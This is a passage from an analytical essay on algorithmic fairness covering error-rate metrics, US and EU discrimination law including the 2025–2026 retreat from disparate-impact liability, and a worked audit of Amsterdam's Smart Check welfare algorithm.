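Robert Long argued in 2021 against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. In Hu's account of his argument, a harmless defendant whom a tool rates as dangerous can complain about the error, but she can't infer from her group's high false positive rate that belonging to the group put her at greater risk of it. Suppose a tool flags 40 of the 100 harmless defendants in a group. If the police then arrest another 100 harmless people from the group, and the tool rates them all as low risk, the group's false positive rate falls from 40% to 20% even though the same 40 people are still flagged.

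Long also points out that a designer can equalize the rates by making predictions about a protected group less accurate. The lender in the earlier example did this when it decided some of group B's applications by lottery. Members of B had good reason to complain, although the metric had improved.

Deborah Hellman defends a more limited role for error rates in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). According to Fleisher, she distinguishes evidence about what to believe from evidence about what to do. Calibration helps a judge estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Error rates are relevant to what the judge should do, which depends on weighing the harm of detaining a harmless person against the harm of releasing a dangerous one. Hellman therefore compares groups by the ratio of their false positive rate to their false negative rate. For COMPAS, ProPublica's figures give a ratio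 of about 1.6 for black defendants (45% to 28%) and 0.5 for white defendants (23% to 48%). The tool seems to err towards caution with black defendants and towards leniency with white defendants.

The coin predictor has ratios of 3 and 1 in the two rooms, even though it uses the same cutoff for everyone. Unequal ratios therefore don't prove that a decision-maker weighs errors differently for different groups. Hellman treats them only as a possible sign of unfairness.

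Fleisher extends this idea to all the metrics. Passing or failing one is evidence about whether a system is fair, but further facts can outweigh or cancel that evidence. An auditor should consider which moral reasons apply and what is known about the causes, and then ask what results a fair system would produce. Suppose a credit score is meant to help people judge whether they can afford a loan. A fair score would be calibrated for each group, and if repayment rates differ between groups, its false positive rates would differ too. That difference is then no evidence against the score. For court decisions about whom to detain, Fleisher gives false positive rates more weight than calibration, because false positives send harmless people to jail.

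A disparity is stronger evidence of unfairness when it would be unlikely in a fair system. Chouldechova showed that unequal base rates account for much of the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates, so the gap is weaker evidence against the tool than it first seems. It may be better evidence of injustice in policing or in society. Fleisher also thinks it reveals such injustice, since he attributes the difference in rearrest rates to oppressive social structures.

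If metrics are evidence of unfairness, it is also riskier to use them as targets. A designer could equalize false positive rates by raising the scores of white defendants, but black defendants would be no better off. Fleisher calls this "news management" because the designer changes the evidence of unfairness without changing its cause.

### Can a worldview still require a metric?

Fleisher's main opponents are contextualists, who hold that each metric is a necessary condition of fairness in some contexts. He counts Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, among them. Michele Loi and two other colleagues describe a school that gives cash to students who would otherwise drop out. They argue that a fair scheme must satisfy separation, the condition behind equalized odds. Fleisher changes the example so that the school also wants to give Black students extra help to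 redress past wrongs. The error rates then differ between groups, but the scheme still seems fair to him.

This counts against deriving a metric from the type of decision alone. It is a weaker objection to deriving one from a full worldview, because the school has changed its view of who has a claim to the money, and the original view could still require separation. Fleisher's other proposed counterexample, paying every student, would satisfy separation, since the true and false positive rates would both be 100% in every group.

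A derivation can therefore still hold if it states all its premises, including who has a claim and how accurate the record is, but it then applies to fewer cases.

### When the decision itself is the problem

Other critics think all these arguments start too late, after an institution has already decided what to predict and how to use the prediction. Ben Green, in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (2022), argue that the injustice often lies in institutions and in what they are deciding.

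One of Fleisher's examples, which he takes from Clinton Castro, shows that the effect of unequal error rates depends on the decision being made. A court uses risk scores to identify defendants who might become violent and offers them free anger-management counselling. Men are more likely than women to commit violent crimes, and the tool wrongly flags a larger share of harmless men than of harmless women. The error gets those men free counselling, but it would send them to jail if the court were choosing whom to detain. The scores and error rates could be identical in the two cases, so an auditor who looked only at them would miss the most important difference, which is what happens to the men who are wrongly flagged.

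Hedden accepts part of this criticism. He says that when an accurate predictor leads to unjust results, the fault may lie in society or in how people use the predictions, and the best remedy may be to change one of those. He compares this to a city that charges drivers to enter at busy times, which is hard on poorer people. The city could keep the charge simple and cut income tax for low earners instead of adding complicated exemptions.

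The analogy works only if someone cuts the tax. A bank can't reform the schools that Rosa attended, and if the government doesn't either, she gains nothing from knowing that the fault lies elsewhere. The structural criticism is most useful to institutions that can change the decision itself. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes one such project in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where researchers and the county built a system to direct rental assistance through proactive outreach.

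### Procedure and treatment at Kiva

Even an institution with a good purpose can be unfair in ways that rates don't measure. Kiva is an American non-profit whose website lets the public lend as little as $25 to borrowers around the world. By early 2026 it had lent $2.4 billion to 6 million people. Its recommender system influences which borrowers each lender sees.

*Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops with nine Kiva employees from five departments. Each workshop had two one-hour sessions, one on how to make search results fair when Kiva knows nothing about a new lender, and one on personalized emails to existing lenders. The employees listed the factors that mattered for fairness to borrowers or lenders, chose the three most important, and considered who would gain or lose from each.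 The researchers sorted the transcripts into themes, then found that the themes matched three kinds of justice from research on workplaces: fair treatment, fair procedure and fair outcomes.

The staff wanted to present borrowers with dignity. Photographs help lenders identify with a borrower, but one participant thought it unfair that a large, clear picture of a smiling face would probably attract more money. Lenders also need to know something about a borrower's circumstances, and many don't read long descriptions.

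The staff disagreed about procedure, specifically how far Kiva should steer lenders. One participant suggested rotating loans through the best positions, as some farmers' markets do with their stalls. Another worried about "playing God" and suggested letting lenders choose between recommendations and searching for themselves. Recommendations based on past loans might narrow what lenders see, but might also keep them coming back, which would fund more borrowers.

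Each workshop agreed on three outcome indicators. The most popular were the number of lenders who lend again and the funding rates of loans that were about to expire or nearly funded. The staff couldn't combine the indicators into an overall judgement, because nobody knew how improving one would affect the others.

Nine employees can't speak for millions of borrowers and lenders, none of whom took part in the study. This matters for the choice of indicators. Repeat lenders may well help borrowers, but Kiva also needs them to keep operating, and no borrower was there to question whether the number of repeat lenders measures fairness. The study is better evidence that the usual metrics leave things out. A platform could fund every group at the same rate while using humiliating photographs or ranking loans by a secret rule. Neither a belief about the record nor a pattern of justice for distributing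 loans would identify these wrongs.

### Is any metric as good as another?

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness (2026)* draws the common lesson from the impossibility theorems that practitioners must explicitly choose which ethical trade-offs to make. People can still make that choice badly, so even if bias depends on a worldview, choosing a worldview that suits a metric is not enough to justify the metric.

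In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) trace the role of choice to Aristotle's principle that equals should be treated equally and unequals unequally. Two people might split a cake in half, but perhaps not if one is starving or did twice the work to earn it. Someone has to decide which differences count, which attributes to protect, and how treatment should vary with the differences that count. But Bothmann and colleagues rule out treating a person with a stronger claim worse than someone with a weaker one. If being sick gives patients a claim to treatment, this excludes the rule on Wilms and Heitz's frontier that treated a group's healthiest members and refused its sickest.

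A judgement can be relative to a standard without being a matter of opinion. People in Leipzig and London can agree that a flat is expensive for Leipzig and cheap for London. Likewise, the original lender's critics and defenders can agree that its approvals fail statistical parity and meet predictive parity. Their agreement doesn't show that the two standards are equally good reasons to approve or refuse a loan. Showing that would require the further claim that no standard can be mistaken, and there are at least three ways to show that a worldview is mistaken.

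The most direct way to test a moral worldview is to check the factual claims it relies on. A hospital manager who said that medical costs reflected medical need equally well for everyone would be wrong, because Obermeyer and colleagues found that black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Facts about consequences matter too. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* identifies cases in which constraints meant to increase fairness made some subgroups significantly worse off. Anyone who supported such a constraint for the sake of those subgroups would have to reconsider.

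People can also apply a worldview inconsistently. A college does this if it trusts test scores when they favour applicants from rich schools but calls the same scores unreliable when they don't, without evidence for the difference. Hu's example raises a similar problem for someone who demands calibration by race because a score should mean the same thing for every individual, since that is equally a reason to demand it by sex, age and disability.

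Counterexamples such as the fetal disorder, the flood and the coins test a principle against judgements that its supporters are reluctant to give up, but they are less decisive than facts because people can disagree about them. For example, Benjamin Eva describes an insurer that scores drivers by credit rating alone. Drivers with bad credit get a risk score of 10% and those with good credit get 5%. Among old drivers, those with bad credit have twice as many accidents, but among young drivers credit makes no difference. Eva considers the scores fair to both age groups because both groups have the same average score and the same average accident rate. Hu thinks the scores are unfair to the young because the insurer sorts them by something irrelevant to how they drive. She adds that writers often don't say whether they mean fairness to individuals, to groups or overall, so they may not be disagreeing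 about the same thing.

These tests don't settle every disagreement. One person thinks the bank may refuse Rosa because her 45% chance of repaying is accurate. Another thinks it should lend to her and bear the expected $75 loss, because poverty lowered her chances. They accept the same facts, and each can apply their view consistently to poor applicants from group A. But both can reject the argument that the bank should lend to Rosa because she will probably repay, since her chance of repaying is below 50%.

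## Unequal treatment and unequal effect in discrimination law

A court that hears a complaint against a bank has to settle the disagreement about Rosa, which philosophers can leave open. American law defines discrimination in two ways, and the two definitions can lead to opposite verdicts on the same facts.

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. A bank does this if it sets a higher cutoff for group B, or if it picks a neutral-looking criterion in order to keep B's members out. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages one group more than others without adequate justification, whatever the motive. Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of an employer who requires every worker to be able to lift 100 pounds.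 If this requirement excludes more women than men, it is legal only when business necessity justifies it.

### Griggs and the three-step test

The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had confined black workers to its lowest-paid department. When the Act took effect in 1965, the company opened its other departments to them but required a high-school diploma or passing scores on general tests. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of black men. Employees hired before these requirements were doing the same jobs satisfactorily without a diploma.

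The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled for the black workers anyway, because Title VII also forbids "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers to employment". In *Griggs*, the old segregation was disparate treatment and the diploma rule had a disparate impact. The two definitions did not conflict, because dropping the rule would have wronged nobody.

Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department, sets out the three steps of a case:

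1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity". This is the business-necessity defence.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity.

Federal credit rules used a similar test until 2026. The original lender, which approves 64 of 100 applicants in group A and 32 of 100 in group B, would probably lose at the first step. At the second, it could reply that its model predicts repayment, since 75% of approved borrowers in both groups repay. Suppose a rival's model also counts rent payments and approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group, so it approves 56 people in A and 38 in B. If a repaid loan earns $200 and a default costs $300, the lender would earn $7,800 with the rival's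 model and $7,200 with its own. A lender that refused to switch would have trouble at the third step, provided the better model applied the same cutoff to everyone, since separate cutoffs for each group would be disparate treatment.

Under disparate impact doctrine, a disparity starts the inquiry but does not decide it, so the doctrine does not require statistical parity. A lender that could predict repayment perfectly should win despite its unequal approval rates, because no other practice would be equally effective. The doctrine helps critics who suspect that the record understates group B's ability to repay, but it offers much less to those who accept the record and object to the history behind it.

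### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines include a four-fifths rule for judging the size of a disparity. An auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest one, and a result below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

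If an employer selected people at the original lender's rates, the calculation would be

32% / 64% = 0.5

and the employer would fail. To pass, it would have to select at least 52 of the 100 applicants in group B. The equalized-odds lender, with rates of 64% and 52%, would just pass at 0.81, although a gap of 12 points remains.

The ratio can mislead when selection rates are very low or high. Rates of 2% and 1% give a ratio of 0.5, but with 100 applicants in each group the difference is one person. Rates of 98% and 80% give 0.82, but the employer rejects group B's members ten times as often as group A's. The guidelines partly allow for this by telling agencies to also consider sample size and statistical significance. The rule is a screening device, and an employer who fails it can still justify the practice.

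### Ricci and the conflict between the definitions

In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, held exams to decide which firefighters to promote. On the lieutenants' exam, 25 of 43 white candidates (58%) and 6 of 19 black candidates (32%) passed, so the black pass rate was 0.54 times the white rate. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and threw out the results. Firefighters who had passed, nearly all of them white, then sued for disparate treatment.

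The Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). Discarding the results because of the successful candidates' race was disparate treatment, and the city could justify this only with a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable. The ratio of 0.54 was not enough because it met only the first of the three steps. The city also needed strong evidence that the exam was unrelated to the job or that the city had refused an equally good alternative. Justice Ginsburg argued in dissent that the city had good reason to doubt the exam, since other fire departments used assessments that tested command skills more directly.

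The decision gives employers more freedom to adjust a test before people take it than after. The Court accepted that an employer may consider fairness to every group while designing an exam. But New Haven discarded the results after particular candidates had studied and passed, and those candidates lost the chance to be considered for promotion.

Each definition suits a different moral view. Under the view legal scholars call anticlassification, the state should ignore group membership and require employers to ignore it too, so New Haven committed the same kind of wrong as Duke Power had when it segregated its workers. Under the view they call antisubordination, the law should remove group disadvantage, so a diploma requirement that carries the effects of segregated schools into the workplace is objectionable even when nobody intends that effect.

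The match is loose, though. Someone who believes in a colour-blind state can support disparate impact as a way of catching employers who hide their motives. Justice Scalia suggested such a version of the doctrine in *Ricci*, one that would only "smoke out" intentional discrimination. Someone who wants to remove group disadvantage may find disparate impact too weak, since the business-necessity defence protects any practice that measures a real difference well enough.

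### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order (Federal Register, 2025) describes equal treatment under the law as a guarantee of "equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes" and calls for a colour-blind society. This is close to "careers open to talents", without Rawls's condition of a fair start. According to the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order also directs all agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to review pending cases that rely on disparate impact.

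An executive order can't repeal a statute, but agencies can change their regulations and stop bringing cases. In July 2026 the Education Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which forbids racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the change took effect at once, without public comment. The standard had mattered most for school discipline, because schools suspend and expel Black students more often. The department argued that fear of enforcement had pushed schools into racial balancing. Civil rights groups replied that discrimination isn't always explicit and that districts will now have less reason to change harmful policies. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission ended its own disparate-impact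 enforcement in August.

In an opinion on employment dated 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. It reasoned that they make employers liable for effects alone, which encourages employers to make decisions based on race to avoid lawsuits. The opinion left Title VII in place but interpreted all three steps in the employer's favour. Under its reading, a worker must trace the disparity to one practice and rule out outside causes. A practice meets the business-necessity test if it is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose, and aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks are presumed to be job-related. An alternative must work equally well at no greater cost, and if that is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

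*Ricci* supports the worry about incentives, since New Haven did respond to a disparity by discriminating. *Griggs* is harder to fit into the opinion's theory, because the Court imposed liability even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office answers that there was at least a serious risk of such intent, and notes that Duke Power introduced its test on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point about Duke Power, but the *Griggs* Court also wrote that Congress was concerned with "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation", which is hard to read as a rule about hidden motives.

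The opinion also puts an employer who discovers a disparity in an awkward position. Refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity is a sign of discrimination, but adopting a neutral practice to change the racial balance is itself discrimination. The employer would have to show that it replaced the old test because the test was unnecessary, even though the disparity probably led it to review the test.

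For automated decisions, the low bar for business necessity matters most. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that civil rights law applies a single test to any screening device, whether it measures what the job requires. If a "rational" justification is enough, an employer hardly has to show that the device measures the right construct. The hospital software that predicted costs instead of medical need would easily have met that low standard.

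The opinion binds no court. Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) warns employers that they can still lose disparate-impact cases under Title VII, and Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* calls the opinion "not an obituary". The EEOC is nonetheless moving in the same direction:

- It plans to withdraw the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the White House has the proposal for review. The law firm Ogletree notes that the official agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but that the agency had not yet issued a final rule. Title VII itself contains no four-fifths rule.
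- In October 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, as Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, reports.
- In July 2026 it voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and job category. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, quotes the agency's view that the data are unnecessary for enforcement and may even promote discrimination. Without them, outsiders would find it harder to detect a disparity in the first place.

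### One lending model before and after July 2026

The change in credit law shows most clearly how a disparity can stop being legally relevant while the data stay the same. For almost fifty years, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, contained an "effects test" taken from *Griggs*. Under that test, a neutral practice with a disproportionate effect could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well with a smaller disparity.

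The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published an amendment to Regulation B, its rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, on 22 April 2026, and the change took effect on 21 July. On its page for the rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, the agency states that it removed the effects test and that the Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability.

Suppose the original lender makes personal loans and refuses to adopt the rival's model. Before 21 July, a refused applicant from group B could argue under the rule that a better model would have narrowed the gap at no cost to the lender. After that date she can't, even if the model, the record and the approval rates are unchanged. Whether she has a claim also depends on the type of loan and where she lives.

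| Loan | Can she challenge the gap without proving intent? |
|---|---|
| Personal loan, federal credit rule, before 21 July 2026 | Yes |
| Personal loan, federal credit rule, from 21 July 2026 | No, unless a court rejects the CFPB's reading of the Act |
| Mortgage, federal Fair Housing Act | Yes, before and after |
| Personal loan, state law that covers disparate impact | Yes, before and after |

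The federal government had already stopped using the test. Hinshaw's *The CFPB’s Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B* quotes an earlier report in which the CFPB said it had closed all parts of its open investigations that relied on disparate impact. The amendment therefore mattered mainly to private plaintiffs and to any later administration that might have resumed enforcement.

Lenders still may not discriminate on purpose. As Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains, the new rule forbids lenders from designing or applying neutral criteria as proxies intended to favour or disadvantage a group. But a machine-learning model can acquire a proxy that nobody intended, as the admissions models did when they inferred gender from application texts, and the amended rule doesn't cover a lender whose model does this.

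The amendment also removes a remedy for people who accept the record but object to its causes. The Act lets lenders run special purpose credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and several large banks used them, but banks and other for-profit lenders may no longer select participants by race, colour, national origin or sex. A bank could still make allowances for people who, like Rosa, grew up poor, as long as it wasn't using poverty as a stand-in for race.

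### The dispute over the credit rule

The CFPB's main reason is the wording of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The agency concludes that this phrase does not refer to the effects of an action, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the agency's acting director, Russell Vought, also presented the amendment as part of removing race-based policies from government.

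The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, makes the opposing case in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Congressional committee reports from the 1970s expressly applied *Griggs* to credit, regulators of both parties followed them for decades, and Congress amended the Act several times without objecting. NCLC overstates its case when it adds that *Griggs* interpreted the same language, because Title VII also forbids practices that "adversely affect" a worker's status because of race, and the credit law has no matching phrase. The CFPB has the stronger argument on the statute's text alone, but not on what Congress said it was doing.

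Neither argument establishes whether lenders *should* have to justify a disparity. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the proposal drew about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Many critics fear that intent will be very hard to prove when a model makes the decision.

Fair-housing groups sued in Washington in May 2026, arguing that the rule conflicts with the Act and that the agency allowed too little time for comment. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in federal district court in Boston (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

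Some states are moving the other way. According to NCLC, Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026, and New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that a disparate impact may be illegal there. Lenders are now challenging such laws with the reasoning from *Ricci*. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that the association has asked a federal court to strike down the rule, arguing that it forces lenders to make race-conscious choices. Executive Order 14281 also directed the Attorney General to examine whether federal authority overrides such state laws, according to NAR's *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.

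### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law draws a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule is indirectly discriminatory if it puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by means that are "appropriate and necessary". The directive has no four-fifths threshold, so courts judge the size of the disadvantage case by case.

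A 2015 case concerned a Bulgarian electricity company that mounted its meters about six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, too high for customers to read, and below two metres elsewhere. The company said it was preventing tampering. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this as a legitimate aim but told the Bulgarian court to examine whether less harmful measures would work and, even if they wouldn't, whether the burden on residents was disproportionate. The inquiry would have ended much sooner if the company had only needed to show that high meters were "rational, convenient, or helpful".

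Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021) that EU non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, which means changing unequal conditions as well as stopping unequal treatment. They call a fairness metric "bias preserving" if a model that perfectly reproduces the outcomes recorded in its data always satisfies it. Equalized odds is bias preserving because such a model makes no errors in either group. Statistical parity is "bias transforming" because it can require decisions that differ from the recorded outcomes. They conclude that anyone who uses a bias-preserving metric to make important decisions in Europe should have to justify keeping the inequality in the data.

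Yeom and Tschantz treated the same property as a virtue when they matched equalized odds with an accurate record. The two sides disagree because they make different assumptions about the record and its history. Wachter and colleagues are right that a metric can't be used to detect an injustice already in its labels, but "bias preserving" is a loaded name. The doctors' decisions in the fetal disorder example satisfied a "bias preserving" metric, and applying a "bias transforming" one would have harmed some of the children.

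European law also limits how a designer may transform the data. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule in the German city of Bremen that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were underrepresented. A lender that set separate cutoffs to reach statistical parity could face a similar objection, so the conflict in *Ricci* isn't unique to the United States.

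### When a system should treat groups differently

Both legal traditions assume that different treatment is suspect. So do most tests of bias in language models, which swap one group for another in a question and check that the answer stays the same. Angelina Wang, Michelle Phan and colleagues (2025) question that assumption in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. A model that avoids every distinction between groups will get some facts wrong. For example, American law on the military draft applies to men but not women. Such a model will also misjudge some harms, since calling Muslims terrorists draws on a damaging stereotype, while calling girls terrorists doesn't.

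The researchers wrote about 16,000 questions in eight sets and tested ten models on them. Some questions have a factual answer, such as what a law permits, and others require a value judgement. In each set, some questions call for distinguishing between two groups and others call for treating them alike. One score measures how often a model draws a distinction when it should. Another measures whether the distinctions it draws are correct, so a model can't do well by finding differences everywhere.

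Models that did very well on existing bias tests often did poorly on these questions, and more capable models weren't reliably better at identifying when a difference between groups mattered. Prompting a model to avoid bias could make its answers worse, because it then treated groups alike where it shouldn't have. This is good evidence that a model can pass a colour-blind test without being able to identify when group membership is relevant.

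The factual questions are easier to defend. If a statute exempts women from the draft, a model that denies the exemption is wrong under any moral view. To set the correct answers to the value questions, the researchers had to decide which distinctions a fair model should draw. Someone who thinks the state should ignore race might reject some of those answers for the same reason they side with the firefighters in *Ricci*.

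## The decisions to settle before choosing a metric, worked through on a welfare algorithm

An agency that wants to use a fairness metric has to make some decisions first, as do the designers of a test for bias. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) argues that the choice of metric must rest on a conception of fairness, which someone has to defend for the case at hand. That holds even though published diagrams can lead practitioners to a metric, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* notes. The table lists eight decisions, ordered so that each can build on the answers above it.

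| Decision | What goes wrong if nobody makes it |
|---|---|
| What is the decision for, and is it a benefit or a burden to the person? | An auditor can't tell which group a gap disadvantages |
| What quality should it respond to (the construct)? | The system predicts whatever someone happened to record |
| How far can we trust the record? | Mistakes in the labels pass for facts about people |
| Which groups should we compare? | Harm can move to a group that nobody checks |
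| Which causes of a difference may count? | The designer keeps or removes a gap without a reason |
| Which errors harm whom? | The metric equalizes an error that matters little |
| Which pattern of justice applies, and how much accuracy may it cost? | The system can reach equality by treating people worse |
| Who has the authority to decide? | The people who build the system answer the moral questions by default |

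Authority comes last here only because an agency has to know what the decisions are before it can assign them. The agency should still settle who makes them before anyone builds a model.

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare algorithm is a good test of the list because so much of it is public. The model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent eight months analysing it. Data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests for the city to run and received the totals. The city couldn't fully reproduce its earlier results when it re-ran parts of its own analysis, so the figures are better evidence of large differences than of small ones.

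### What a flag is for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and may send it to investigators. They can request bank records, summon the applicant or, in some cases, visit her home unannounced. Her payments may be late during the investigation. The city finds no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations, according to figures from a city official in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The Smart Check algorithm was meant to take over the caseworker's first check. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, reject a larger share of those it investigated, and save €2.4 million a year.

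A flag is a burden to someone whose application is in order. For other applicants, the city saw it partly as a benefit. According to *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city wanted to stop residents from receiving money they weren't entitled to and then falling into debt. On this view, an applicant who has made a mistake is better off if the city catches it early. Anke van der Vliet, a member of a committee that advised the city on behalf of benefit recipients, asked about the plan, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" An auditor needs an answer to that too, because whether a high detection rate is good for a group depends on whether detection helps or hurts the people in it.

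The construct was "investigation-worthiness", which is different from fraud. An application may need a closer look because the applicant hid her savings or because she misread the form. Suppose she misread it and investigators visit her home. She is a false positive if the construct is fraud, but if it is any serious error in an application, the model classified her correctly and she won't appear in a count of wrongful investigations.

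The advisory committee, the Participation Council, estimated that around 3% of applications were fraudulent. Caseworkers were flagging about 7% of people, so even if they had caught every fraudster, more than half of the people they flagged would have committed no fraud.

### The first model by four metrics

Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model. A positive prediction means the model flagged someone, so a false positive is someone it flagged unnecessarily.

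| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged (statistical parity) | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrong flags as a share of people who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags (false discovery rate) | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |

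Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of the measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the false discovery rate, which predictive parity equalizes, because a larger share of their flags were mistaken. A defender of the model could correctly cite that figure, much as Northpointe did in defending COMPAS.

How large a gap looks also depends on whether it is expressed as a difference or a ratio. The false positive shares differ by only 4 percentage points, but the same figures mean that non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged.

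The city had three datasets: the training and test data, a "pre-pilot" set of applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and the live pilot of 2023. Lighthouse Reports doesn't say which one these figures describe. The 29% fits its statement that non-Dutch applicants in the pre-pilot were 30% more likely to be wrongly selected. But the figures also imply that a large share of applicants were worth investigating, which looks more like the training data, where over half the cases had that label. If the figures come from the training data, they cover only people whom caseworkers had already chosen to investigate, rather than all applicants. In either case, they describe the model before the city corrected it and don't show how the corrected model performed in the pilot.

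The implied label rates take one step to work out. Wrong flags were 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.88% of those who needed no investigation, so the share who needed none is

17.68 / 43.88 = 40.3%

and the other 59.7% had the label "investigation-worthy". For Dutch applicants, 13.70 / 25.86 = 53.0%, which leaves 47.0% with the label.

The two groups' label rates therefore differ by 12.7 points, while their flag rates differ by 18.5. By Yeom and Tschantz's test, the model amplified the disparity by nearly 6 points even if every label was correct. If only half of the label gap was real, the flag gap exceeded the real gap by about 12 points.

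The city could not have blamed unequal base rates for most of the flagging gap. Among people who needed investigating, the model flagged 59% of non-Dutch applicants and 44% of Dutch ones. Among people who didn't, it flagged 44% and 26%. If it had flagged non-Dutch applicants at the Dutch rates, the overall gap would have been about 2 points instead of 18.5. This doesn't prove that the model applied different standards to the groups, since people with the same label can have different risks and everyone faced the same cutoff.

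### How far to trust the labels

These calculations treat the labels as correct, but the city admitted that its labelling left room for subjective interpretation. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs an AI lab at the University of Amsterdam that the city consulted, warned that such data carry historic biases.

A small amount of bias in the labels would change the comparison. Suppose that for 4 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, the model's flag and the matching label were both wrong. The true number of wrong flags would rise from 17.7 to 21.7 per 100 applicants, or 41% of all flags on the group. If the Dutch labels were accurate, the false discovery rate would then be higher for non-Dutch applicants, and they would fare worse on all four measures.

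The way caseworkers selected people may matter more than the way they labelled them. When the city tested its old process, it found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women, whereas the model was more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants and men. Perhaps caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker grounds. Fewer of those investigations would then have found anything, and a model trained on the results would have learned that Dutch applicants were low-risk. Lighthouse Reports doesn't test this explanation, but it would account for why the model's bias was the opposite of the caseworkers'. Critics therefore can't assume that a model simply copies the prejudices of the people it learned from.

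To find out, the city could have investigated a random sample of applications. That would have put some blameless people through an investigation to get better data, which is itself a moral choice.

### Which groups, and which causes

The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. None was a protected characteristic such as gender or nationality, but the disparities still appeared because other features can be correlated with group membership.

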